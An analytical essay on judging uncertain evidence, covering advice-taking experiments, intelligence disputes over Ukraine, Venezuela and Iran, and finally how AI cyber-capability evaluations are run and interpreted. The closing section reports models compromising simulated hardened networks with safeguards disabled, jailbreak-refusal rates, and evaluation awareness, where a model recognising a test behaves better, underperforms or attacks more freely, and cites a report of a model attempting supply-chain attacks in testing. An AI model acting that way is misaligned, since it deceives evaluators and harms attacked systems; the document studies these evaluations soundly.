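Sample sizes worked better than confidence intervals, though participants still paid far too little for good studies and far too much for poor ones. They also bid slightly more for the same result when it came with a 99 percent confidence interval instead of a 95 percent one. The two intervals contain the same information, so participants evidently did not understand them.

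Intelligence reports have no sample size, but analysts could describe the evidence in a similarly concrete way. A minister may learn more from "one defector, whom we have not been able to question" than from "low confidence". Nobody seems to have tested this on officials. A bare count of sources can also mislead if they all repeat the same person.

### Holding on to a first view

Psychologists who study advice-taking usually ask people for an estimate, show them an adviser's figure and let them revise. The share of the gap between the two figures that people close corresponds to k in the formula. A 2006 review by Silvia Bonaccio and Reeshad Dalal found that people consistently give their own first view too much weight. This may be partly because they know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's.

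A decision-maker who gives advice too little weight loses little accuracy if the adviser is equally accurate and their errors are independent. Moving halfway toward the adviser's estimate cuts the average squared error by 50 percent. Moving only 30 percent of the way still cuts it by 42 percent, because the error becomes 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58 of the original. The loss is much greater if the adviser knows far more than the decision-maker, as an intelligence agency often should.

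Climate negotiators showed this habit on a subject they knew well. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues questioned 217 policymakers, including eight heads of delegation, at the 2015 Paris climate conference (*COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*). The policymakers estimated how likely global warming by 2100 was to fall within each of four ranges. They then saw the main climate models' forecasts for a particular emissions path and gave new probabilities for that path.

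About 19 percent of the policymakers at the conference adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, and 61 percent moved towards it, but overall their answers stayed closer to their first views than to the forecast. A group of 140 business students who had started with similar views moved further towards the forecast. Active negotiators ended up further from it than the other policymakers, perhaps because they did not want to depart from their country's position. Some participants may also have doubted that emissions would follow the path in the question, in which case they were less stubborn than their answers suggest.

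The aid experiment seems to contradict this, because its participants reacted too strongly to imprecise studies. The stakes may explain the difference, since the aid officials were judging a made-up programme, while the negotiators were judging forecasts on which their governments had taken a public position. Familiarity probably mattered too, because the participants in the aid experiment who knew most about the programmes changed their views least. A minister may therefore accept a weak report about an unfamiliar country too readily and resist a strong one about a country they have dealt with for years.

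Policymakers also responded to how the forecasts were displayed. Some saw only the average and the range that covered 90 percent of the models' predictions. Others also saw a dot for each model, and they tended to move their own estimates closer to the forecast. The dots made the disagreement between models more visible, but policymakers did not rate the information as less credible. The dots had no effect on the students, which is a reason to test such displays on the officials who will use them.

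Many policymakers at the conference also disliked unknown probabilities as such. In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti found that this dislike did not depend on a policymaker's country or skill with numbers. Training in statistics may therefore help officials understand a range of probabilities without making them more comfortable with it.

### Personal impressions and weapon counts

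Leaders and their intelligence agencies can also disagree because they look at different evidence. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used archives to compare how the two groups judged an adversary's intentions in three cases: British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and American assessments of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. Leaders relied heavily on personal meetings and events they found vivid, while the agencies looked mainly at the adversary's weapons and forces.

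After meeting Adolf Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who would keep his word. Ronald Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped persuade him that Soviet intentions were changing, even though the Soviet arsenal looked as threatening as ever. Chamberlain was disastrously wrong and Reagan largely right, so neither a leader's impression nor a weapons count is always the better guide to intentions.

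Three cases are too few to show how common the pattern is, and leaders don't choose at random whom to meet. But the pattern suggests a more precise missile count would have done little to change either man's mind. A briefer who wants to be heard may have to discuss the leader's own evidence, for instance by asking whether the adversary would have behaved the same way at the meeting if he had been lying.

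### From insurers and aid officials to security officials

Insurers respond to uncertainty by raising the price, which is clearly the cautious choice for them. A minister has no clearly cautious choice when the agencies disagree about the plant, because evacuating the town and waiting may both feel cautious. The 25 to 30 percent surcharge therefore can't be used to predict whether uncertainty would make a government readier to act, or by how much.

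In the closest test with security officials, Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiment at the National War College, disagreement among analysts made officials keener to wait, even when waiting was unlikely to help. But the officials were deciding on risky operations such as a hostage rescue, and they might have reacted differently if inaction had seemed more dangerous than acting.

The bias towards good news is also hard to apply to threat assessments. The aid officials wanted their programmes to work, so good news was also the news they wanted. News of a nerve-agent plant is bad for most ministers but may be welcome to one who has been arguing for an attack. The experiments, which used school enrolment, suggest only that people shift their beliefs more towards what they would like to be true.

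The loss of credibility seems more likely to carry over, since it appeared among the public in several experiments and among insurers in the case of fires. The tendency to cling to a first view also seems likely to carry over. The climate negotiators were senior officials representing governments on a high-stakes subject, so they were much more like ministers than the aid workers were. However, none of these experiments involved secret sources, a deadline of hours or an adversary trying to deceive.

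### The warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

In autumn 2021 US intelligence agencies concluded that Russia was preparing a large-scale invasion of Ukraine. Washington shared much of the intelligence with its allies, and in November Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, briefed NATO members in Brussels. Britain and the Baltic states were convinced, but most of the others were sceptical, according to *Road to War*, a Washington Post reconstruction published in August 2022. When Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv and had to leave overland.

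The sceptics mostly accepted that Russian troops were massing near the border but disagreed about what the troops were for. In March 2022 General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, told Le Monde that French intelligence had expected a conquest of Ukraine to be monstrously costly and believed Russia had other options. To someone who held this view, the build-up looked like a way to extract concessions.

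Different initial estimates of the chance of invasion can explain much of the disagreement without any bias. Suppose a real Russian invasion plan was ten times as likely as a bluff to produce the intelligence. A government that started at 50 percent should then have moved to 91 percent, and one that started at 5 percent should have moved only to 34. If the second government also thought a convincing bluff would look almost the same, so that the evidence was only twice as likely under a real plan, it should have ended below 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why sharing intelligence may not produce agreement. The allies also had to argue about how likely an invasion was beforehand and what a bluff would look like.

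The experiments suggest that the sceptics may have changed their minds even less than this. France and Germany had dealt with Vladimir Putin for years and had put great effort into diplomacy with him, so they already had firm views. Nobody can check this, because no ally has published its probability estimates from before and after the American briefings.

Trust in the source also mattered. Officials in Paris and Berlin remembered the confident American claims about Iraq's weapons, and Washington withheld some details to protect its sources. European leaders' own intelligence services also disagreed with the Americans. People in the experiments lost some trust in both sources when the sources disagreed, but leaders may side with their own service. The experiments didn't test this, because their participants had no prior tie to either source.

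Personal impressions of Putin differed. Emmanuel Macron met him in Moscow on 7 February 2022 and said the next day that Putin had assured him there would be no escalation, which the Kremlin disputed. The CIA's director, William Burns, had spoken to Putin by telephone while visiting Moscow the previous November and came back more worried. Burns had gone there with detailed intelligence about the invasion plans, which probably affected how he took Putin's answers. This fits Yarhi-Milo's finding only in part, because Burns, an intelligence chief, was also relying on a personal exchange.

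Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had a separate reason to play down the warnings in public. He told The Washington Post in August 2022 that open talk of an invasion would have cost the country $7 billion a month and left it weaker when the attack came. His calm statements are poor evidence of how likely he thought an invasion was, because a leader can believe a warning and still judge that announcing it would do more harm than good.

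The Americans correctly predicted the invasion, but many US officials wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days. French intelligence correctly judged that the war would do Russia enormous damage, but assumed that this would stop Putin. If the allies had separated the question of whether Putin planned to invade from the question of how much the war would hurt Russia, they could have accepted the American answer to the first and the French answer to the second. Even a government that put the chance of invasion at only 34 percent had good reason to take modest precautions, such as moving its staff out of Kyiv.

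## When leaders reject or punish unwelcome assessments

Leaders are as free to disbelieve their own intelligence agencies as the French and German governments were to disbelieve the American warnings about Ukraine. Rovner therefore asks why some leaders risk a scandal by pressing an agency to change its conclusions instead of ignoring them.

He attributes this to domestic politics, and expects leaders to pressure intelligence agencies when they have publicly committed to a policy and a group that doubts it can punish them for it. Such a *critical constituency* might be the voters, the leader's own party, the legislature or a single-issue lobby. Suppose a minister has told parliament that the chemical plant across the border makes nerve agent, and parliament is about to vote on bombing it. If the agencies then put the chance that this is true at 30 percent, the minister will look weak by backing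 down or reckless by carrying on. An estimate of 90 percent would avoid this problem, because members of parliament assume that the agencies have secret evidence and are nonpartisan. If the minister had said nothing in public, or if nobody in parliament objected to the policy, the 30 percent estimate would do little political harm.

Rovner tested his theory on American intelligence about Vietnam and Soviet forces, and on American and British intelligence before the Iraq war. Domestic politics explained these cases better than leaders' personalities or the agencies' organisation. He studied only six episodes, too few to show how often leaders pressure agencies. His theory also implies that using intelligence to sell a policy becomes less effective with repetition, because each use makes the agencies look less independent.

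### Orders, hints, selective use and retaliation

The table combines four types of politicization that Curlee distinguishes with warning signs that she and Emily Harding of CSIS describe.

| Type | What the leader does | Signs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct orders | Demands a conclusion, or appoints people who will supply it | Instructions to take a particular line; edits that reverse a finding | General William Westmoreland cut estimates of enemy strength in Vietnam in 1967, over a CIA analyst's objections |
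| Hints | Lets analysts see which answer would be welcome | Repeated requests on the same question; exclusion from meetings; mockery for missing the "obvious" | Pressure under Nixon and Ford for harsher estimates of Soviet forces |
| Selective use | Leaves the assessment alone but promotes only what helps | Raw reports bypass the analysts; dissents stay secret | The Pentagon's handling of reports on Iraq in 2002 |
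| Retaliation | Punishes people for their conclusions | Dismissals, lost security clearances, public denunciation | According to critics, the loss of 37 clearances in August 2025 |

Direct orders to change an assessment are probably the rarest form of pressure because they leave evidence. Rovner thinks leaders more often appoint a sympathetic agency head. Hints are much harder to prove. In the 1980s Robert Gates, then a deputy director of the CIA, edited analysts' drafts heavily and sent many back. He said he was raising standards, but some analysts believed he would pass on only hawkish conclusions.

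Agencies can politicize intelligence too, by slanting an assessment or leaking it to sabotage a policy. Rovner describes how suspicion between leaders and agencies feeds on itself. Richard Nixon believed the CIA had helped John F. Kennedy beat him in 1960 by encouraging the myth of a Soviet lead in missiles. As president he treated the agency as an enemy, and some of its analysts made little effort to hide their dislike of him.

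Curlee cites the political scientist Richard Betts's observation that analysts and policymakers often accuse each other of "politicization" when they merely disagree. The accusation alone is therefore weak evidence of politicization. It helps to ask whether a request for a new assessment came with new evidence, whether it specified the answer, and what happened to the people who gave a different answer.

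### The Tren de Aragua assessment

In January 2025, the White House asked the National Intelligence Council (NIC) whether Venezuela's government had directed the gang Tren de Aragua to invade the United States. Curlee, who passed on the request, recalls that it matched the conditions of the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 almost word for word. President Trump invoked the act despite the council's answer. Five days later, The New York Times reported the answer, and the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation into the leak.

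The request to reconsider came on 24 March, after the president had publicly committed himself and the finding had leaked. Harding reconstructed the exchange from press reports of leaked emails. Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to the intelligence director, Tulsi Gabbard, asked for a new assessment that reflected "basic common sense". He argued that flooding the country with migrants was a hostile act even if Venezuela was not directing the gang. On 3 April he reportedly wrote that the document needed rewriting so that it "is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president. A spokesperson for Gabbard's office called the report of these emails "false and fabricated".

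Harding also gives an innocent explanation: new interviews with detained migrants had come in since February, and Kent wanted the council to consider them. That could explain the March request but not the April email, which, if genuine, gives a political reason.

The new memorandum of 7 April kept the main conclusion. It said that some Venezuelan officials might cooperate with the gang for money, explained at length how analysts had weighed the migrants' statements, and listed evidence, such as weapons transfers, that would change the analysts' minds. The government released it on 5 May after a public records request from the Freedom of the Press Foundation (2025).

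Eight days later Gabbard removed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said the two opposed the president, according to AP's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump’s daily brief* (2025). The office also cited whistleblower complaints that Collins had deliberately undermined Trump's agenda, according to Colorado Politics' *Gabbard purges ‘Biden holdovers’ on National Intelligence Council* (2025). A year later an unnamed intelligence official told Reuters, without offering evidence, that the two had created a "toxic work environment" and had a history of politicizing intelligence.

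Curlee says Collins lost his job because he would not change his position. The timing supports her claim, but she is not a neutral source, since she says the same administration fired her for being transgender. Harding finds the charges against the two officials very hard to believe.

The administration also used intelligence selectively in court. In June 2025, lawyers for Venezuelan migrants complained in ACLU's *Petitioners-Appellants’ Opposed Motion for Leave to Supplement the Record* (2025) that the government had relied heavily on an FBI assessment without submitting the council's memorandum. The government opposed their request to add the memorandum to the record. The FBI had only partly dissented from it.

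The case fits Rovner's theory well, though it adds judges to his list of critical constituencies. Judges could block the deportations, so the administration had as much reason to want the agencies' support in court as in Congress.

### The damage to Iran's nuclear sites

On 22 June 2025, American aircraft and missiles struck three Iranian nuclear sites. Within hours, before any agency could have assessed the damage, Trump announced that the sites had been "totally obliterated". A Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) report, based on little more than a day's information, then estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only months.

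People briefed on the report told The New York Times that it described the damage as moderate to severe and expressed "low confidence" in the estimated delay. According to The Irish Times' *US-Iran*, which carried the article, much depended on an assumption about Fordow, the deepest site. If the damage there was at least moderate, the site was unusable and Iran would not try to rebuild it. If not, Iran could make a crude weapon within months. The report remained secret, and a lawyer for Trump disputed the newspaper's description of it.

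The White House called the DIA's assessment "flat-out wrong". CIA Director John Ratcliffe said a "historically reliable and accurate" source had shown that several key facilities "were destroyed" and would take years to rebuild. Gabbard made a similar statement. ABC News' *Trump's latest rejection of intelligence assessments reflects a long distrust* reported that she also pointed out that the DIA had only low confidence in its finding.

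The CIA and the DIA may both have been right, because they were apparently answering different questions. Ratcliffe and Gabbard described how long it would take to rebuild the damaged facilities, while the DIA estimated the delay to the whole programme. Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative* points out that Iran would not need to rebuild all three sites to make a weapon, especially if it had hidden equipment or uranium elsewhere. Secretary of State Marco Rubio made a better argument for a long delay when he said that the strikes had destroyed the plant that turned uranium gas into metal, a step needed for a bomb. Outside experts agreed that this was a bottleneck, unless Iran had a second, secret plant.

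The DIA's "low confidence" in its estimate was also a reason to wait for more evidence rather than dismiss the estimate in favour of the president's claim. No intelligence official had directly repeated the word "obliterated".

The White House quoted Israeli and even Iranian statements that supported its view, and said it would share less intelligence with Congress because of the leak. The administration later removed the DIA's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Curlee says it did so because his agency had contradicted the president. *Missing Intelligence*, a 2026 commentary by Dan Lomas and Matthew Savill of the British defence institute RUSI, says more cautiously that the contradiction was "apparently" more important than the leak.

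Trump had rejected Gabbard's assessment of Iran before the strikes. She had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. When reporters reminded Trump of this in June, he said that the intelligence agencies were wrong, and when he heard that the statement was Gabbard's, he said "She's wrong", according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard resigns as director of national intelligence* (2026). Gabbard then said that the media had misrepresented her, and stressed that she had also mentioned Iran's large stock of enriched uranium.

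### The decision for war with Iran

In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and the opening strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran's government survived, fired on countries across the region and proved willing to close the Strait of Hormuz, a vital shipping route. No pre-war assessment is fully public, so the table relies mostly on leaks and press accounts.

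| Question before the war | What the agencies reportedly thought | What leaders said |
|---|---|---|
| Would the regime fall? | Hardliners might replace Khamenei, though no outcome was certain | Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, reportedly suggested it might |
| Would Iran threaten the strait? | Yes, this was a risk | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth: "We planned for it" |
| Would Iran attack the Gulf states? | Accounts conflict | Trump said the attacks were a surprise |

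Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* argues, mainly from press accounts of the White House debate, that Trump received clear warnings and overruled them. Netanyahu visited Washington in early February and argued that Iran's forces would collapse quickly. Ratcliffe reportedly called the idea of regime change "farcical", and Rubio dismissed it with an obscenity. The article calls this "permission capture", because the president preferred people who made action sound easy. The regime's survival suggests the sceptics were right, but advisers have a reason to tell reporters they opposed a war once it has gone badly.

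It is also possible that the assessments were contested and Trump made a defensible choice that turned out badly. The CIA had not claimed certainty about any outcome. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, set out the military risks but reportedly made no recommendation. American forces had captured Venezuela's president with few losses in January, which may have made another quick success seem likely. *When Warning Loses to Permission* considers this reading and rejects it because senior advisers had dismissed regime change without hedging. That reply is strong if Trump's aim was regime change, but weaker if he mainly wanted to damage Iran's weapons, since he could have agreed with his advisers about the regime and still chosen to attack.

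A third explanation is that the agencies were wrong. Michael Rubin of the American Enterprise Institute argued in the Washington Examiner's *The intelligence community fails on Iran* (2026) that the CIA and the DIA had expected Iran to retaliate against Israel, but not against countries as far apart as Cyprus, Azerbaijan and Oman. He suspects that officials leaked a more flattering assessment to distract from this mistake. Trump said he was surprised, which fits Rubin's account, but leaks contradicted Trump within days, and Rubin gives no source for his account. Lomas and Savill argue that an administration expecting such attacks would probably have moved more air defences to the Gulf beforehand. If they are right, leaders probably did not expect the attacks, but they may still have been warned.

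The public evidence for the first reading is strongest on regime change, because several accounts agree that American officials doubted it. On the attacks across the region, the evidence cannot show whether the agencies failed to warn leaders or leaders failed to heed a warning.

In Rovner's terms, the decision looks more like neglect than politicization, since no public account describes an order to change the pre-war analysis. Trump does accept some of what the agencies tell him. People familiar with the matter said a CIA assessment had helped persuade him to back Venezuela's vice president over the opposition leader, according to Mint's *CIA concluded regime loyalists were best placed to lead Venezuela after Maduro*, a Wall Street Journal report from January 2026. His officials had requested that assessment, and it supported his belief that stability required the backing of the army and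 other elites.

### The CIA's withdrawal from joint assessments

A dispute between the CIA and Gabbard's office made it harder for leaders to get a joint view on Iran. In June 2026 Reuters reported, in an article carried by Daily Sabah, that the CIA had greatly reduced its contributions to the NIC's assessments. Two people with direct knowledge said the agency no longer regularly took part in those on Iran.

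The unnamed sources traced the dispute mainly to a task force that Gabbard had set up in April 2025 to root out politicization and declassify documents. The CIA reportedly thought the group ignored the rules for handling secrets, while officials in Gabbard's office said the CIA was blocking the group's access to classified material. Relations got worse that August when Gabbard revoked the security clearances of 37 people, which exposed an undercover CIA officer. She accused the 37 of politicizing and leaking intelligence but gave no proof.

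At one point in 2025 the CIA also stopped distributing the council's reports on a network it controls. A US official said this lasted only "a few hours" and was a "processing issue".

In November, Banco and Landay (2026) reported in the Reuters article *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that the effects had outlasted Gabbard's departure in June. According to the full text on NDTV, five current and former officials said that none of the council's assessments since the CIA's move had focused on the Iran war. Rubin's March article had criticised the council for a leaked assessment that the conflict would not change the regime. Both accounts can be true if that assessment dealt with the regime's stability rather than the war as a whole.

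Both agencies deny that their cooperation has broken down, and a spokeswoman for the intelligence director's office said in June that it worked with the CIA daily. However, one US official conceded that Gabbard "did not utilise" the council, and praised her successor, Jay Clayton, for recognising its value. Clayton took over in August and has resumed briefing Congress on threats to elections. Two people familiar with the matter and a former official said those briefings had stopped in 2025.

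The CIA's withdrawal resembles what Rovner calls self-isolation, in which agencies that fear manipulation keep to their own work and leaders then find that work less useful. Self-isolation also makes it easier for leaders to use intelligence selectively.

Two former officials and one current official also told Reuters that some analysts now avoid writing assessments that conflict with the White House's views. They did not name the subjects. If they are right, the leader loses useful information even when an assessment happens to be true.

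Suppose the chemical plant is equally likely to make nerve agent or pesticide, and analysts identify either product correctly 80 percent of the time. When they report nerve agent, they are right 80 percent of the time. Now suppose the minister wants to hear "nerve agent", and frightened analysts change half of their "pesticide" findings to "nerve agent". They will then report nerve agent in 90 percent of cases where the plant makes it and 60 percent where it does not. This makes the report the minister wants less reliable, as the chance that it is right falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent. A report of pesticide is still right 80 percent of the time, because only analysts who believe it will risk writing it.

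### The administration's case

The Trump administration says it is removing existing political bias. Its main example is the January 2017 assessment that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election to help Trump. In May 2025, Ratcliffe asked CIA analysts to review how that assessment was made. Jenna McLaughlin described the results for NPR that July in *CIA reviews report on Russian interference in the 2016 U.S. presidential election*.

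The reviewers found faults in the assessment. It was rushed, agency heads were unusually involved, and too few experts had seen the key intelligence. It also included the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump compiled for his political opponents. Curlee, a critic of the administration, accepts that the dossier was included over senior analysts' objections. But the reviewers considered the assessment's conclusions defensible. An opinion article in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) quotes a finding that the assessment was "robust" and consistent with Directive 203, the agencies' rules for analysis.

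Ratcliffe went much further than the reviewers, writing on social media that former officials had manipulated intelligence and silenced dissent to "get Trump". According to Wiggins (2025), the assessment's principal author, now retired, replied that no superior had interfered with the findings on Russia and called the review a political move to placate the president. A bipartisan Senate inquiry had also supported the original assessment. Faults in how analysts worked are a good reason to recheck their conclusions, but they do not show that the conclusions were wrong.

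Gabbard went further, accusing President Obama of ordering a narrative he knew to be false. Her office, ODNI, published documents to support the accusation. *Russia Hoax Whistleblower Threatened, Multiple Attempts to Report Wrongdoing Were Ignored* (ODNI, 2025) includes an official's account of spending years trying to expose "manipulated intelligence". The office also released a long critique that the House Intelligence Committee had written in 2020.

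In *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, Betts expects the criminal charges the administration has sought over this to fail. He judges that the administration's own abuses far outweigh any lapses by the agencies. But he thinks few people on either side will accept the other's reading of the evidence, and that whichever party is out of power may come to see the agencies as its opponent's tool.

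Under the same administration, the CIA also retracted 19 older finished reports on subjects such as white-nationalist terrorism. Ratcliffe said they had failed to meet standards of objectivity. Stabile (2026), in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, examined one of them, on women's role in white supremacist violence, and found its analysis strong. An agency should be able to withdraw bad work, but readers need to know what was wrong with it.

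In July 2026 the White House published raw intelligence reports to support Trump's claim that China had interfered in the 2020 election. The intelligence agencies had jointly concluded that China did not try to affect the result. Curlee points out that one CIA note in the release had no date, author or description of its source, so readers could not judge how much to trust it. A selection made by one side of the dispute cannot show whether the analysts weighed all the evidence fairly, though raw reports may sometimes show that they missed something.

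### Proposed reforms

Most of the proposed reforms would make pressure easier to see without preventing it. Curlee wants Congress to turn the agencies' analytic standards into law. The law would require a director who recalled or substantially revised an assessment to explain why in writing to the intelligence committees and to preserve any dissents. It would have applied to the 19 retracted reports. Kent could still have asked for a second look at Tren de Aragua, but if the result had changed, the director would have had to give Congress a reason.

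She also proposes written notice to Congress when a director removes the council's chair, and an independent review of the decision. Notice alone would have changed little for Collins, because his removal was public within a day. A review could have checked the changing explanations for his removal, as long as the ombudsman who carried it out did not report to Gabbard.

Curlee's strongest proposal is to make appeal panels' findings on security clearances binding and to ban mass revocations of former officials' clearances. Officials who lose a clearance can already appeal to a panel, but the head of their agency may ignore its advice. Her proposal would take away a means of punishment instead of only exposing its use. It would probably face a court challenge, because presidents regard access to secrets as theirs to control.

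*When Warning Loses to Permission* proposes giving Congress a record of what the agencies thought before any use of force, including their confidence levels, dissents and gaps in the evidence. Such a record could have settled much of the argument over the 2026 war, including whether anyone expected Iran to attack the Gulf states. The article also calls for a standing board, independent of the intelligence director, to review analysis, but notes that oversight could be used for partisan ends too.

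Wider sharing also brings a greater risk of leaks. Betts does not expect more secrecy but would prefer it, because analysts and leaders can disagree more calmly when neither expects to read about the dispute in the press. But secrecy would also have hidden the disagreements over Tren de Aragua and the June 2025 strikes from the public, so it would protect a leader who distorts intelligence as well as one who challenges it in good faith.

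Betts suggests appointing intelligence chiefs from the opposing party, or for fixed terms that do not end with an administration. A fixed term helps only if the president respects it. FBI directors have ten-year terms, but Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017 after less than four years. Rubin would instead abolish the NIC, which he considers redundant and partisan. If he is right, that would remove one source of bias, but it would also remove the body that writes the joint assessments.

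A bipartisan group of former officials at Stanford University's Hoover Institution is drawing up plans to rebuild the intelligence agencies under the next administration. If Rovner is right, any president will still be tempted to press the agencies to support his or her policies. Governments could reduce that temptation by quoting intelligence less often in public, but voters and legislators would then have less evidence for judging those policies.

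## Why evaluations of advanced AI give doubtful and conflicting results

Developers and government testers publish much of the evidence behind threat assessments of AI systems, but the published results can conflict. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test of an OpenAI model by the security company Irregular, found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". But *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that the same model took over a hardened company network in every run it completed.

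### From a task to a threat judgement

A *capability evaluation* is a test of whether an AI system can do something dangerous. Testers choose a task that stands in for the danger, such as taking over a simulated network, and score the system on it. They infer from the score what the system could do to real targets. The developer then compares that estimate with a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which it has said it will add safeguards or hold back.

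A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in two ways. It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Nobody can test the first ability directly without attacking systems such as hospitals or power grids, so testers have to use substitutes.

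The tasks in an evaluation may be too unlike real ones. Early hacking tests used puzzles from hacking competitions. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) criticised these as too simple and unrealistic, partly because nobody is watching for the attacker. AISI therefore began building *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks with a realistic layout and some defensive software.

The score depends partly on how hard the testers try to draw out the model's ability. Models read and write text in small units called tokens, and testers usually limit how many a model can use. In April 2026 AISI allowed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 100 million tokens on each range, and the model was still improving when it reached that limit.

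Long tests are expensive, so testers often run only a few. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in May, Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent. Digital Watch's earlier *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gave GPT-5.5 2 successes in 10 on the same simulated network, a difference too small to show that the model had changed.

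A high score can also reflect an easy or familiar test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39 percent on a version rebuilt from flaws found in the previous three months. It may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the new ones may be harder. Either way, the 39 percent score is the better guide to how the model would do against current software.

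Predicting a model's real-world behaviour from a test also assumes that the model behaves the same way in both. *Evaluation awareness*, a system's recognition that it is being tested, can make this assumption false. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or make less effort. It may also attack more freely because it treats the victims as imaginary.

Finally, someone has to decide whether the evidence meets the threshold. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level. That phrase fits a 5 percent chance as well as a 60 percent one, so Sherman Kent would have asked what odds the company meant. OpenAI later said more clearly that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level, Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

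### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

A model that takes over a network in a test has shown that it can, but one that fails doesn't necessarily lack the ability. It may have run out of tokens, had poor tools or got stuck on a step unrelated to the skill being tested. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, the model never finished. AISI explained that it had got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. By mid-May, Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

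Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, a test will reveal the ability 60 percent of the time. If it doesn't, a flaw in the test will wrongly indicate the ability 2 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a positive result raises the chance that the model has the ability to about 97 percent, while a negative result lowers it only to about 29 percent.

- After a success, the chance that the model has the ability is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.02), or 97 percent.
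- After a failure, it is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.98), or 29 percent.

The failure should reassure a minister only a little. If the testers worked harder and could reveal the ability 95 percent of the time, a failure would cut the chance that the AI has it to 5 percent. A report of a failure is therefore difficult to use unless it describes how hard the testers tried. Repeating the test helps less than it seems to, because ten attempts with the same bad instructions may all fail for the same reason. In Lohn's terms, a success adds a lot to belief, but a failure may reduce plausibility only a little.

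Success has its own weakness, which is that it shows only what the model can do under the conditions of the test.

### Zero Energy

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated network that AISI spent five months building. The network belonged to a fictional company that does sensitive research. It had separate corporate, management and research sections, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated computer for administrators. The AI model started on an attacker's machine with a network connection but no login. It had to obtain a scrambled copy of the research administrator's password, which an attacker can use to log in. AISI gave it no hints and had not planted a way in.

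GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in the 11 that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in twelve runs give 95 percent confidence that the true success rate in this test is above 78 percent, so the main doubts are about the test conditions rather than the number of runs.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with them. OpenAI reports that with safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks. If each new trick had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, someone who tried eight would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the tricks would overlap, and OpenAI might notice the attempts. AISI's test is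 more directly relevant to people who don't have to get past safeguards, such as a thief who has stolen the model.

The network also had no person or AI system watching for intruders or responding to alarms, though it did run automatic protection software. The lack of defenders probably made the attack much easier. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's 42.6, which would have given a good security team time to notice. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection (52 versus 51 percent), although it was clearly better at finding and exploiting flaws.

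A mistake in the router's setup let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise". The test is therefore poor evidence of whether the models can break into a network, though it is good evidence of what they can do once inside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

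Several smaller conditions also affected the difficulty. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. Both made the attack easier. But the network had no careless employees or forgotten old machines, which attackers often exploit, and AISI had cut off the internet, so the models could not look anything up. A bigger budget, better tools or a human guide might have improved their performance.

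AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. This is a reasonable description of the models' skill inside a network, but it would be wrong for their chance of success against a defended company, because the extra access and the lack of defenders made the attacks easier.

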